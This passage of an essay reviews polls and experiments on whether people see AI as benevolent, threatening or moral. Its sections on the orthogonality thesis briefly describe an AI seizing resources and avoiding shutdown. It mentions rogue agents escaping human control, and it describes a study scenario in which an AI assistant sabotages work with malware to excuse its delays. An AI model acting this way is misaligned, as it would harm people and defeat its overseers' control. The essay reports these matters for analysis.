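The share of participants who were white also fell, from 74% in May 2023 to 63% in August 2024, and non-white participants gave warmer metaphors. This shift probably explains little of the rise in warmth, because a change of 11 percentage points moves the overall average by only about a tenth of the gap between the two groups.

A bigger worry is that Prolific users are unusual. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared how 1,510 Prolific users and 1,099 adults from a more representative sample answered the same survey about AI. The two groups differed on 82% of the questions. Of the Prolific users, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other group. The Prolific users also expected less harm from AI, so the metaphors in Cheng and colleagues' study may be warmer than the country as a whole would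 have given. But they saw less mind in AI too, so the study may have understated how human-like AI seems to most Americans.

### A friend or a pleasant product?

Two airline passengers might both call a refund chatbot a friend but expect different things from it. One expects it to mention the cash refund she didn't know to ask for, even though the airline would rather she took a voucher, while the other expects it to be cheerful and quick. Only the first thinks the chatbot means well, and a warmth score doesn't capture that difference.

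Some of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected are about usefulness. One participant compared AI to a personal assistant because it gets tasks done right "most of the time", which is praise for its reliability. Companies also call these products "assistants", so some participants may have been repeating the label. The metaphor could therefore have become more common as more products used that label, even if nobody's opinion of AI improved.

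The scoring can also miss what a participant meant. One person compared AI to someone who will "help you when you need but don't really care about you". This answer clearly denies good will, but it went into the "friend" cluster. Another compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but might suddenly bite, and that answer was scored as warm. The folklore cluster, which was warm on average, includes both a fairy godmother and a wolf in sheep's clothing.

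Warmer metaphors for AI were associated with more trust in it. One of the three trust questions, whether "AI will have a positive effect on most people", was meant to capture benevolence. But someone could agree with that statement without thinking AI means well, since things without intentions, such as penicillin, can also benefit most people.

A survey from the same period asked about motives more directly. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. Their survey supplemented the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which tracks American attitudes to AI. They asked to what extent current large language models, such as ChatGPT, had each of 14 capacities, including "being friendly with humans", "having their own motivations" and "upholding human values".

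Even a high rating for friendliness would not show that people thought these models meant well, because the question was about their capacity to be friendly, and someone with bad intentions, such as a con artist, can be very friendly.

The researchers used factor analysis, which groups questions that the same people tend to answer in similar ways. Friendliness was grouped with being rational, thinking analytically, keeping to safe goals and upholding human values. Having motives was grouped with deciding one's own goals and seeking power, and feelings formed a third group with emotions. If respondents had taken friendliness as a sign of good will, it should have been grouped with having motives, or at least with having feelings. Respondents who called ChatGPT friendly may have meant that it was well made and safe to use. When they thought about an AI having motives of its own, they imagined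 something closer to ambition than to kindness.

These answers are an early baseline from when ChatGPT was about six months old, and it appears that no one has published a repeat of the questions on friendliness and motives. The main AIMS survey has continued, and its latest results suggest that the trend towards seeing AI as more human-like may not have lasted. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026) reports that more Americans saw emotions and feelings in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but by November 2026 the share had fallen back to its 2021 level. People also felt less socially connected to AI. A person can see less feeling in a chatbot and still find it kind, but Cheng and colleagues' data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether perceived warmth has kept rising.

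*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people attributed benevolence to ChatGPT, which is fairly direct evidence that people see it as well-meaning. The paper also reports a survey comparing 101 regular users of ChatGPT with 101 regular users of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. All of them had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, so they had experience on which to judge it.

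When participants ranked 16 roles that their chatbot might play, ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" and "tool" highest and "servant" above "friend", while Replika users ranked "friend" first. Replika users also reported much more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, were more willing to confide in it, and attributed much more mind to it (an average of 5.74, compared with 3.81 for ChatGPT).

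Although users were much more likely to call Replika a friend, they did not rate it clearly higher than ChatGPT for moral agency. Replika averaged 5.04 and ChatGPT 4.77, a gap small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that calling a chatbot a friend does not mean crediting it with a better character. But the scale included items such as whether the chatbot "has a sense for what is right and wrong", so it measured something closer to moral competence than to good will. A user could think that Replika understands right and wrong no better than ChatGPT does and still believe that it cares about her more. Manoli and colleagues' follow-up interviews with 30 of the participants give some reason to doubt that users believed this in any ordinary sense. They found people who were deeply attached to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.

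Friendly answers also don't guarantee that people will think a chatbot is honest. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants gave a chatbot's answers an average rating of 5.22 out of 7 for being warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic. The same participants' average trust in AI chatbots was 3.43, below the midpoint, on four statements that included "AI chatbots have integrity". The first rating was of one chatbot's answers and the second was of chatbots in general, so some participants may have thought this chatbot better than most. Also, three of the four trust statements were about reliability or trust in general. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a warm manner convinces people of good character.

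Everyday users report a similar mixture. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed 1,505 US adults in May 2026, of whom 1,163 used chatbots or other large language models. Far more users said AI had improved their creativity than worsened it (45% against 8%), and far more often felt optimistic than threatened when they thought about AI (28% against 9%). Yet 22% said they had felt manipulated while using a chatbot. Some of them may have blamed the company behind it, but they had all at some point doubted that the chatbot's help was entirely for their own good.

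## The view that AI is a threat, and whether threat means ill will

Polls with quite different questions show that more Americans expect AI to do harm than good, and that their worry has grown since ChatGPT appeared. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people think AI means well, because people also expect harm from things like asbestos and icy roads, which have no intentions or character. Fear of AI reflects a judgement of its character only if people fear it because of what they think it wants.

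### Five years of the AIMS survey

The main AIMS survey has tracked the worry that AI is a threat since before ChatGPT was released. The Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit, runs the survey and asks a new sample of US adults 86 questions in each wave. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

| Wave | US adults surveyed |
|---|---|
| November to December 2021 | 1,232 |
| April to June 2023 | 1,169 |
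| November to December 2024 | 1,099 |
| November 2025 | 1,151 |
| November 2026 | 1,344 |

The Sentience Institute reports that Americans have become more worried about AI harming them personally, people in the USA and future people. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that just over 82% believed in 2026 that sentient machines will harm humans, up from 69% in 2021.

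That is Gault's paraphrase, and it is unclear which group of people the figures describe. The survey's usual way of counting also makes such figures look more dramatic than they are. Pauketat and colleagues explain that "agreement" includes people who only somewhat agree, and that the percentages leave out everyone who had no opinion. If 25 out of 100 people had no opinion, for example, 82% agreement would mean that about 62 of the 100 agreed. In 2024, the average answer to the threat questions was 4.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, much closer to "somewhat agree" than to "strongly agree".

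Perceived threat from AI was already rising between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared the two years' waves on 93 measures and found statistically significant changes in only nine, including perceived threat. People also saw more mind in AI and reported reading and watching more about it. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that rapid progress in AI and media coverage of its risks both contributed to the rise in perceived threat.

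By 2026, though, Americans saw no more emotion in AI than they had in 2021, and the share who thought some current AIs were sentient had barely changed (18%, then 17%). So it's unlikely that they became more afraid because AI seemed more like a living creature. They could still have come to think that it wants power, since people can imagine a machine with ambitions but no feelings.

Americans also became less sympathetic to AI over the same period. The share who agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards for them fell from 59% to 51%. Pauketat and colleagues had raised the possibility of such a trade-off in 2023, when the decline was still too small to rule out chance. People may withdraw sympathy from AI because they regard it as an enemy or because they regard it as equipment. One respondent in 2026 described AI as "something that is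 not human to be controlled by humans", which could reflect either view.

### Polls of Americans in 2026

Other polls have found similar views. Roser compared five surveys of US adults from 2026 and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were in the middle. The ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021, when Pew first asked the question, to more than five to one in June 2026. Concern was common in both parties, at 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans.

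One measure of worry about AI, the share of Americans who think it does more harm than good, fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). In 2026, another 52% thought it does equal amounts of harm and good.

The share of people who give a positive answer about AI depends heavily on whether pollsters offer a middle answer. The Pew and Gallup surveys offered one, and only 9% of respondents in each answered positively. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer, and 34% expected more good while 53% expected more harm. The questions differ in other ways too, but many people who choose a middle answer would probably say something good about AI if pressed.

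In the same poll, 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac conducted the poll after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, systems that act on their own and escape human control.

The question was whether AI *could potentially* threaten human survival, and a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred has good reason to be very concerned. The 73% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people expect AI to kill everyone. Respondents' policy preferences were also more moderate than that figure might suggest. Given four options for the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

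### Other countries are more cheerful

Americans are unusually concerned about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of the countries. In 25 of them, most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

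The three exceptions were the US, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Worry was also high in other Western countries, including the UK, Canada and the Netherlands. Diego-Rosell told Gault that already living with a lot of stress or worry may affect how people see AI, but that Gallup's data can't separate this effect from a reaction to AI itself.

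Gallup's positive results are partly due to how it worded its questions. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK. When interviewers asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, many participants refused to choose. One said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore replaced the question with separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot but worries about her job can report both feelings to Gallup, but she has to weigh one against the other to answer Pew's question.

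Gallup also explained what it meant by AI, giving examples such as writing text and answering questions and naming some tools familiar to people in each country. It did not ask attitude questions of anyone who had never heard of AI. This approach probably led respondents to think of products they could use today, whereas a question about "future AI systems" could lead them to imagine something much stranger.

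People in other countries seem less positive about AI when pollsters ask them to weigh concern against excitement. In Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in a later Pew survey of 37 countries. Gallup and Pew surveyed different sets of countries, so question wording can't explain the whole contrast between their results. But the Gallup result doesn't show that people outside the US are unafraid of AI.

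The regional pattern holds across pollsters. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more excited about AI products, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

### Four kinds of fear

Suppose a city puts an AI in charge of its water supply, and thousands of people fall ill. The AI might have misread a sensor and added too much chlorine. It might have skipped a filter to save money, because nobody had told it that health mattered more than the budget. A criminal might have broken into the system and ordered it to contaminate the water. Or the AI might have wanted to hurt people.

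AI could cause harm through an accident, indifference, misuse by people, or ill will. After any of these, a person could reasonably tell a pollster that AI is dangerous, but only ill will would make the AI malevolent.

Indifference is the hardest to classify. If a human engineer skipped a filter to save money, people would call the engineer callous. But anyone who thinks an AI can't care about anything might regard an AI that did the same as they would a badly designed pump.

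Sorting the main poll results by which of these fears could lie behind them shows how little the polls reveal about character.

| What people said | Share of US adults | Fears that fit the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI will be harmful to humans (AIMS, 2026) | 82% | Any of the four |
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% | Any of the four |
| They are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% | Any of the four |
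| They worry more about humans using AI to harm humanity (Quinnipiac) | 52% | Misuse |
| They worry more about autonomous AI agents harming humanity (Quinnipiac) | 33% | Accident, indifference or ill will |
| They are not confident that most people will use AI appropriately and effectively (Rainie and Anderson) | 50% | Misuse or accident |
| By replacing people in most tasks, AI will undermine our sense of purpose (Rainie and Anderson) | 64% | Indifference, if any |

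No row isolates ill will. The last row barely fits the scheme, because an AI could take over most human work while functioning perfectly and doing what its owners asked. The view that AI will weaken the bonds between people, which 69% of US adults expressed to Rainie and Anderson, fits just as poorly. A person could hold that view of a chatbot they consider honest and kind, and might even think its kindness is the problem, if people come to prefer it to their friends.

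The most informative question is the one in the Quinnipiac University Poll that made people choose whether misuse or autonomous agents worried them more. They chose misuse by 52% to 33%. Since 73% of the same respondents were concerned about human survival, at least 40% had that concern but didn't choose autonomous agents as their bigger worry. Many of them may have been thinking of a government or a terrorist using AI. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

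The share of Americans who think AI is malevolent could be higher or lower than 33%. People had to say which danger worried them more, so someone could believe that AI agents are malicious and still worry more about dictators, perhaps because dictators are already here. The 33% may also include people who worry about autonomous agents doing harm by mistake, such as by wiping a hospital's records.

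Some AIMS results fit better with the idea that people see ill will in AI. In 2026, 85% of Americans wanted AI to be subservient to humans and 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI. People don't usually demand obedience from ordinary tools, so respondents who want AI to be subservient may well suspect that it could have aims of its own. But those aims needn't be hostile. A hospital expects even well-meaning trainees to follow orders, because trainees make mistakes. And some people may support the ban for the AI's sake, to avoid creating a machine that can suffer.

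Jacy Reese Anthis, who works on the survey, told Gault that the reasons for the growing hostility include "slop" (low-quality material made with AI), data centres and job losses. People can resent all of these without thinking that any AI means them harm.

The clearest description of AI as having something like ill will comes from a South African participant in one of Gallup's test interviews. He said, "This thing is gonna kill us", and explained that if AI knows how people think, it knows their weaknesses. An interest in people's weaknesses suggests an enemy rather than a faulty machine, so he seems to have been imagining an AI that wants to hurt people. He also spoke with some pride of ChatGPT as the 15th employee of the company he ran.

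### Liking AI and fearing it

Many people are both optimistic and worried about AI. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from Melbourne Business School, covers 47 countries and reports that 68% of people are optimistic about AI and 61% are worried about it. Those figures add up to 129%, so at least 29% of people must be both. Ipsos also found that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often feel both.

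One reason is that people picture different AI systems when they answer different questions. When Lau and Nugroho's interviewers asked what AI meant to them, participants mostly talked about chatbots, and some in South Africa used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI in general. The Americans who gave Cheng and colleagues warm metaphors for AI may also have been thinking of a chatbot that had just helped them with an email. People who tell a pollster that AI could threaten human survival are probably thinking of a much more powerful system, one that may not exist yet. A person can consistently find today's chatbots friendly and dread what companies will build in ten years.

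People also separate what AI does for them from what it will do to others. A British participant in the Gallup interviews was not very worried personally but did worry about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. Such a person might describe AI as a helpful assistant and still say that it will do the country more harm than good.

Even when people are judging a single system, they can think it means well without thinking it is safe. A well-meaning person can still do a lot of damage through incompetence. Similarly, a user who finds a medical chatbot kind might still be afraid that it will recommend the wrong dose.

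Americans use AI more than they did in 2021, and they also worry about it more. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Gallup's survey found that frequent users generally trust AI more and worry about it less, though it can't show whether using AI reduces worry or less worried people are more willing to use it. Use and worry can both rise if frequent users are less worried than other people but nearly everyone is more worried than they used to be.

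### Prolific users are less worried

Some of the apparent contradiction comes from who was surveyed. Cheng and colleagues collected their warm metaphors from Prolific users. In Pauketat and colleagues' comparison from late 2024, Prolific users averaged 4.47 out of 7 for perceived threat, while a more representative sample averaged 4.72. Support for a ban on sentient AI was also lower on Prolific, at 57% compared with 66%.

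Adjusting for the ways in which Prolific users differ, such as having more education and more experience with AI, does not remove the gap in perceived threat. Pauketat and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates how much of a gap between two groups comes from differences in their make-up, and the differences they measured explained none of this one. If the two samples had matched on those characteristics, the gap would have been about 40% wider, at about 0.35 of a point instead of 0.25. Prolific users are less worried for some other reason, which nobody has identified.

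The more representative sample also has limits. AIMS recruits people through commercial survey panels and balances the sample to match the US census on traits such as age, income and education. Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random, and gives an example of how opt-in polls can mislead. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random.

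Recruiting participants from Prolific is a bigger problem for measuring how afraid people are than for finding out what makes them more or less afraid. Suppose Prolific users rate every chatbot half a point less threatening than other people would. If researchers show half of them a polite chatbot and the other half a rude one, both averages will be half a point too low, but the difference between them will still be right. The difference will be wrong only if Prolific users react to politeness differently from other people, perhaps because they have talked to so many polite chatbots that they no longer notice it.

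## How intelligence, manner and past acts change the judgement

People who learn only that an AI is highly intelligent expect it to be more moral. Myers and Everett found this repeatedly in nine preregistered experiments with about 3,900 British participants recruited through Prolific. A friendly tone seems to affect people's judgement less than one might expect, but a single AI's misconduct can make them think worse of AI in general.

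### A cleverer machine seems more moral

In Study 1a, 695 participants read about either OmegaAI or a man called Tom. They learned that experts had found OmegaAI or Tom to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants rated both traits from 1 to 7, although the description mentioned only one.

OmegaAI's average morality score was 2.55 when the experts had called it unintelligent and 3.49 when they had called it highly intelligent. Tom's score also rose, from 4.25 to 4.85. Intelligence accounted for 11% of the variation in morality ratings that remained after allowing for the difference between Tom and OmegaAI (partial eta squared = 0.11). Participants rated even the highly intelligent OmegaAI as less moral than the average person, with an average of −0.76 on a scale from −3 to 3 where 0 meant equally moral, according to the supplement to Myers and Everett's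 paper.

In Study 1b, 739 participants rated OmegaAI or Tom before and after a breakthrough. At first, the character was very low in either intelligence or morality. Then an advance in machine learning (for OmegaAI) or a pill (for Tom) raised that trait to a superhuman level. When the trait was intelligence, OmegaAI's morality score rose from 2.43 to 3.54, while Tom's rose only from 3.99 to 4.22. Tom may have gained less because people don't think a man needs to be intelligent to be moral, so they had rated him near the middle of the scale from the start.

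Both studies compare a very stupid AI with a very clever one. In practice, people are more likely to hear that a capable AI has become more capable. One of the four pilot studies came closer to this by starting with a system comparable to ChatGPT and making it superintelligent. Its morality score rose from 3.22 to 3.46, a much smaller gain than in Study 1b. But its intelligence score also rose less, by about 1 point compared with 3.4, because participants already thought the system fairly intelligent. In both the pilot and Study 1b, people rated the AI roughly a quarter to a third of a point more moral for each extra point of intelligence, which suggests they would think a slightly cleverer chatbot only slightly more moral.

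People also infer intelligence from morality. In Study 1b, describing OmegaAI as superhumanly moral raised its intelligence score from 4.26 to 5.25. This could be a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves people's impression of others. Myers and Everett argue that a halo can't fully explain their results, partly because greater morality raised perceived intelligence more than greater intelligence raised perceived morality. That rules out a halo that affects every trait equally, but a halo may well affect some traits more than others. Participants were also told very little else about the machine. People who know only that an imaginary machine is brilliant will probably draw on that to some extent when they have to rate its morality.

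In an earlier study by Koverola and colleagues, by contrast, humans who had gained superhuman mental abilities through brain technology seemed less moral. Myers and Everett suggest that people find such enhancement unnatural, a worry that would not apply to a machine. But Tom also became superhuman artificially, and participants thought slightly better of him afterwards, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

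In Study 1a, participants who read about morality gave the machine less credit and less discredit than the person. When experts had called them extremely moral, participants rated Tom's morality at 6.50 and OmegaAI's at 5.86. When experts had called them very low in morality, participants rated Tom's at 1.99 and OmegaAI's at 2.76. Shank and colleagues had already found this pattern before ChatGPT existed, and it seems to persist even when researchers tell people outright how moral the machine is.

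### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

A more intelligent machine might well know more about right and wrong, but concluding that it also cares more is a bigger step. Myers and Everett therefore measured moral competence and moral motivation separately in their last three studies. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are, so even someone with immoral goals could count as highly intelligent.

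In Study 2b, 362 participants rated OmegaAI or Tom before and after a breakthrough in intelligence.

| Average score (1–7) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaAI's moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 |
| Tom's moral competence | 3.22 | 5.63 |
| OmegaAI's moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 |
| Tom's moral motivation | 3.94 | 4.78 |

Perceived competence rose by about the same amount for OmegaAI as for the man, Tom, but perceived motivation rose about twice as much for OmegaAI (*d* = 1.07) as for Tom (*d* = 0.56). Here, *d* is the average change divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the change varied between participants.

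OmegaAI gained more than Tom, but participants still didn't rate the brilliant machine as kinder than the brilliant man. OmegaAI started more than a point below Tom and ended about a quarter of a point below him. Part of its gain may come from the fairness question, which is partly about impartiality.

Study 3 asked 365 people directly how much the breakthrough would change each quality, using a slider from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased), with 0 meaning no change. On average, they expected OmegaAI's moral motivation to increase, with an effect size of 0.92. The effect size for Tom was 0.89, so OmegaAI's advantage had disappeared. The finding that people expect intelligence to improve motives therefore looks more reliable than the finding that they expect this more strongly of machines.

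### Can a brilliant machine have terrible goals?

Many AI safety researchers would say these participants are mistaken. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Stuart Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Armstrong writes that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", except for goals too complex to be feasible and goals about the agent's own intelligence.

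The argument treats intelligence as skill at predicting the world and choosing actions that achieve a goal. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at making paperclips and might eventually take apart human bodies for raw material. Its skill never gives it a reason to care about the people. Armstrong makes the same point by asking how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

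The thesis draws on an older idea, associated with David Hume, that facts about how the world is cannot by themselves establish how it ought to be. An AI could know exactly how much its victims would suffer and have no wish to prevent it. Proponents add that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, a claim called instrumental convergence. If this is true, even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could come into conflict with people.

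Some philosophers link intelligence and goodness more closely. Socrates argued that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, can argue that a more intelligent agent would be better at discovering them. That would make the agent more morally competent, but to show that it would also behave well, they need the further claim that anyone who fully recognises a moral reason is moved by it, which Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau have defended. Intelligent psychopaths are a difficulty for this view, though its defenders can reply that a psychopath knows what other people call wrong without really understanding why it is wrong.

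Another reply relies on logical consistency. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any agent must claim certain rights for itself, such as the freedom it needs to act, and that it contradicts itself if it denies those rights to other agents. Mark Waser used this principle to argue that AI systems would converge on certain moral systems, given only mild constraints. I find this unconvincing as a safeguard, because the paperclip-maker could avoid the contradiction by taking the metal without ever claiming a right to anything.

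Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, and he accepts that intelligence and good values might still go together in practice. Someone can therefore believe that cleverer AI systems tend to be kinder without contradicting him. Myers and Everett acknowledge that their participants may not reject the thesis in its strict form. To find out, researchers would have to ask people whether a superintelligent AI *could* be cruel. Many would presumably say yes, because they have seen science fiction films.

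### Right about today's models, perhaps for the wrong reason

The participants' rule of thumb may work fairly well for now. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable AI models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, which they attribute mainly to safety training. For example, developers have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Developers also employ testers to provoke the model into behaving badly so that the behaviour can be corrected.

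Similarly, cars with powerful engines usually have good brakes, so a buyer who judges the brakes by the engine will often be right. But the brakes are good because manufacturers fit better ones to cars they know will go fast. Putting a bigger engine in an old hatchback doesn't improve its brakes.

People who judge an AI's morality by its intelligence could badly misjudge a powerful model that a company has released without safety training, or one that users have trained to ignore its safeguards. They could also misjudge models if competition led companies to spend less on safety. Myers and Everett warn that if voters and politicians assume smarter AI is automatically safer, they may stop demanding the work that makes it safer.

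Even for today's models, the evidence supports only part of what participants inferred. A model that agrees with people about moral dilemmas has shown some moral competence, but Myers and Everett doubt that safety training, which rewards a model for behaving as people prefer, gives it any concern for human welfare.

However, nobody asked the participants for their reasons. Some may have assumed that a company able to build a superintelligent AI would also take care to make it behave well, which would be a much better reason than believing that intelligence brings kindness. Myers and Everett think this explanation is less likely, because the story mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence and because people drew the same inference about Tom, who has no developers. But participants could have had different reasons for their judgements of the AI and of Tom.

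### More moral but no less dangerous

Thinking better of a cleverer AI didn't reliably make participants less afraid of it.

| What participants read about the AI | Change in perceived morality | Change in perceived danger |
|---|---|---|
| Experts expect AI to surpass humans, compared with never matching them (pilot) | +0.63 | +1.03 |
| It succeeds at vaccine research, compared with failing (pilot) | +0.93 | −0.32 |
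| A ChatGPT-like system becomes superintelligent (pilot) | +0.24 | +0.83 |
| A basic autonomous agent becomes superintelligent (pilot) | +0.44 | +0.89 |
| High intelligence, compared with low (Study 1a) | +0.94 | +0.01 |
| Low intelligence becomes superhuman (Study 1b) | +1.11 | +0.02 |
| High ability to achieve goals, compared with low (Study 2a) | +1.26 (motivation) | −0.11 |
| Low ability to achieve goals becomes superhuman (Study 2b) | +1.75 (motivation) | −0.37 |

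The three increases in danger are clear. The changes in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a are small enough to be due to chance, and the evidence for the other two decreases is weak. The vaccine study also doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because curing disease is morally good as well as clever. Participants in Study 3, who rated the change directly, expected a superintelligent OmegaAI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

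Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence makes an AI seem more able to do harm but also makes it seem to care more about avoiding harm. Study 3 fits this explanation. Participants who expected a larger increase in moral motivation tended to expect a smaller increase in danger, while moral competence had no such link with danger.

The AI's starting level of intelligence may matter too. Participants rated the very unintelligent AIs in the four numbered studies between 4.4 and 4.7 out of 7 for danger, but rated the ChatGPT-like system and the basic agent only about 4. People may see the least danger in AIs of middling intelligence, because a stupid AI can blunder and a brilliant one is powerful. If so, making a very stupid AI brilliant could replace one fear with another and leave the danger score unchanged. These ratings come from separate experiments, so the idea would need its own test.

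The results for trust were more consistent. Myers and Everett write that higher intelligence increased trust across all their studies, but according to their supplement, trust in the ChatGPT-like system fell slightly when it became superintelligent, from 3.82 to 3.64.

These participants all judged OmegaAI from a few paragraphs of text, without seeing it solve a problem or hearing how it spoke. They were also all in Britain, and people elsewhere might connect intelligence and goodness differently.

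### A warm manner is not enough

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment in which people talked to the AI they were judging. The communication researchers Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people chat with a bot about stress for about six minutes. The bot was warm with some participants, using expressions of care and emojis, and formal, logical and efficient with others.

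Participants then read a moral dilemma in which people might be harmed, with lives at stake in only one of its two versions. The bot gave a scripted answer that was either utilitarian, accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one, or deontological, following the rule that causing harm is always wrong. Participants rated how far the bot could make deliberate choices and be held responsible for them, how much moral emotion (such as concern and sympathy) it had, and how trustworthy it was.

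Tone alone had little influence on how much moral emotion or moral agency people saw in a bot. Its effect depended on whether it suited the situation. When the stakes were low, people tended to see more moral emotion in the warm bot and to trust it more. When lives were at stake, they saw more moral emotion and more agency in the formal bot, especially if it gave the utilitarian answer.

Participants also saw slightly more moral emotion overall in the utilitarian bot than in the one that refused to harm anyone. Zhang had expected the willingness to sacrifice someone to seem cold to people. She suggests that participants may have taken it as concern for saving as many people as possible.

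These findings count against the idea that companies can make people think well of a chatbot's character just by making it gush. But the experiment combined two tones, two levels of severity and two answers, so each combination had only about 56 people if the groups were equal. Results that depend on a particular combination are often hard to repeat with groups that small, and Dolan doesn't report how large the effects were. The participants were also mostly young, urban and well educated.

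*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to disagree about the value of a pleasant manner. It reports a survey of 758 people, mostly students in Malaysia, who imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude for advice on dilemmas about issues such as abortion, consent and religious belief. They rated the chatbots on four qualities, as well as on agency and morality. "Morality" here meant the ability to tell right from wrong, which is closer to moral competence than to good character.

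The researchers estimated, in standard deviations, how strongly each quality was linked to morality, both directly and through agency. For example, respondents who rated chatbots one standard deviation more intelligent tended to rate them 0.20 standard deviations more moral, with the other qualities held constant.

| Perceived quality | Direct link to morality | Link through agency |
|---|---|---|
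| Likeability | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Intelligence | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Seeming alive | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Human-likeness | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Only likeability and intelligence have clear direct links to perceived morality. People who found chatbots pleasant or clever tended to think them more moral whether or not they saw them as acting on their own intentions. The other two qualities have clear links only through agency, so people who found chatbots lively or human-like tended to think them more moral only to the extent that they also saw such intentions.

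The link with intelligence agrees with the results of Myers and Everett's experiments, this time in a different country and with familiar chatbots. The link with likeability is harder to interpret because Liew and colleagues didn't vary how likeable the chatbots were. Respondents may have liked chatbots because they thought them moral, or enthusiasts may have given high scores for everything. Zhang and Zhao did vary warmth, and its overall effect was weak, so I doubt that a pleasant manner by itself changes moral judgements much.

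Good writing may have a larger effect. Aharoni and colleagues asked people to judge ten pairs of answers to moral questions, with one answer in each pair written by an undergraduate and the other by ChatGPT-4. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that people rate language models' answers more highly because of their style. Aharoni and Eddy Nahmias have published a reply. If style is the reason, it could also help explain why intelligence and morality seem to go together, since a fluent answer makes a chatbot look both clever and thoughtful. But participants rated answers, and a reader can admire a well-argued answer without thinking that its author is good.

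### One bad AI can spoil the reputation of others

A passenger who catches an airline's refund chatbot lying might think worse of that chatbot, of all airline chatbots or of AI in general. Psychologists call it moral spillover when a judgement of one individual affects judgements of others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested for it in two experiments with 720 and 684 US participants from Prolific.

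Participants read about either an AI or a human assistant at work. In the bad version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and many colleagues get into trouble for poor performance as a result. In the neutral version, it downloads ordinary software and everyone gets on with their work.

Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do bad things, such as breaking the law after an authority figure had told them not to. The researchers call this negative moral agency, though it is closer to character because it concerns how someone is disposed to behave.

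| Group that participants rated | Expected wrongdoing after the neutral act (1–7) | After the bad act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (Study 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants (Study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (Study 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
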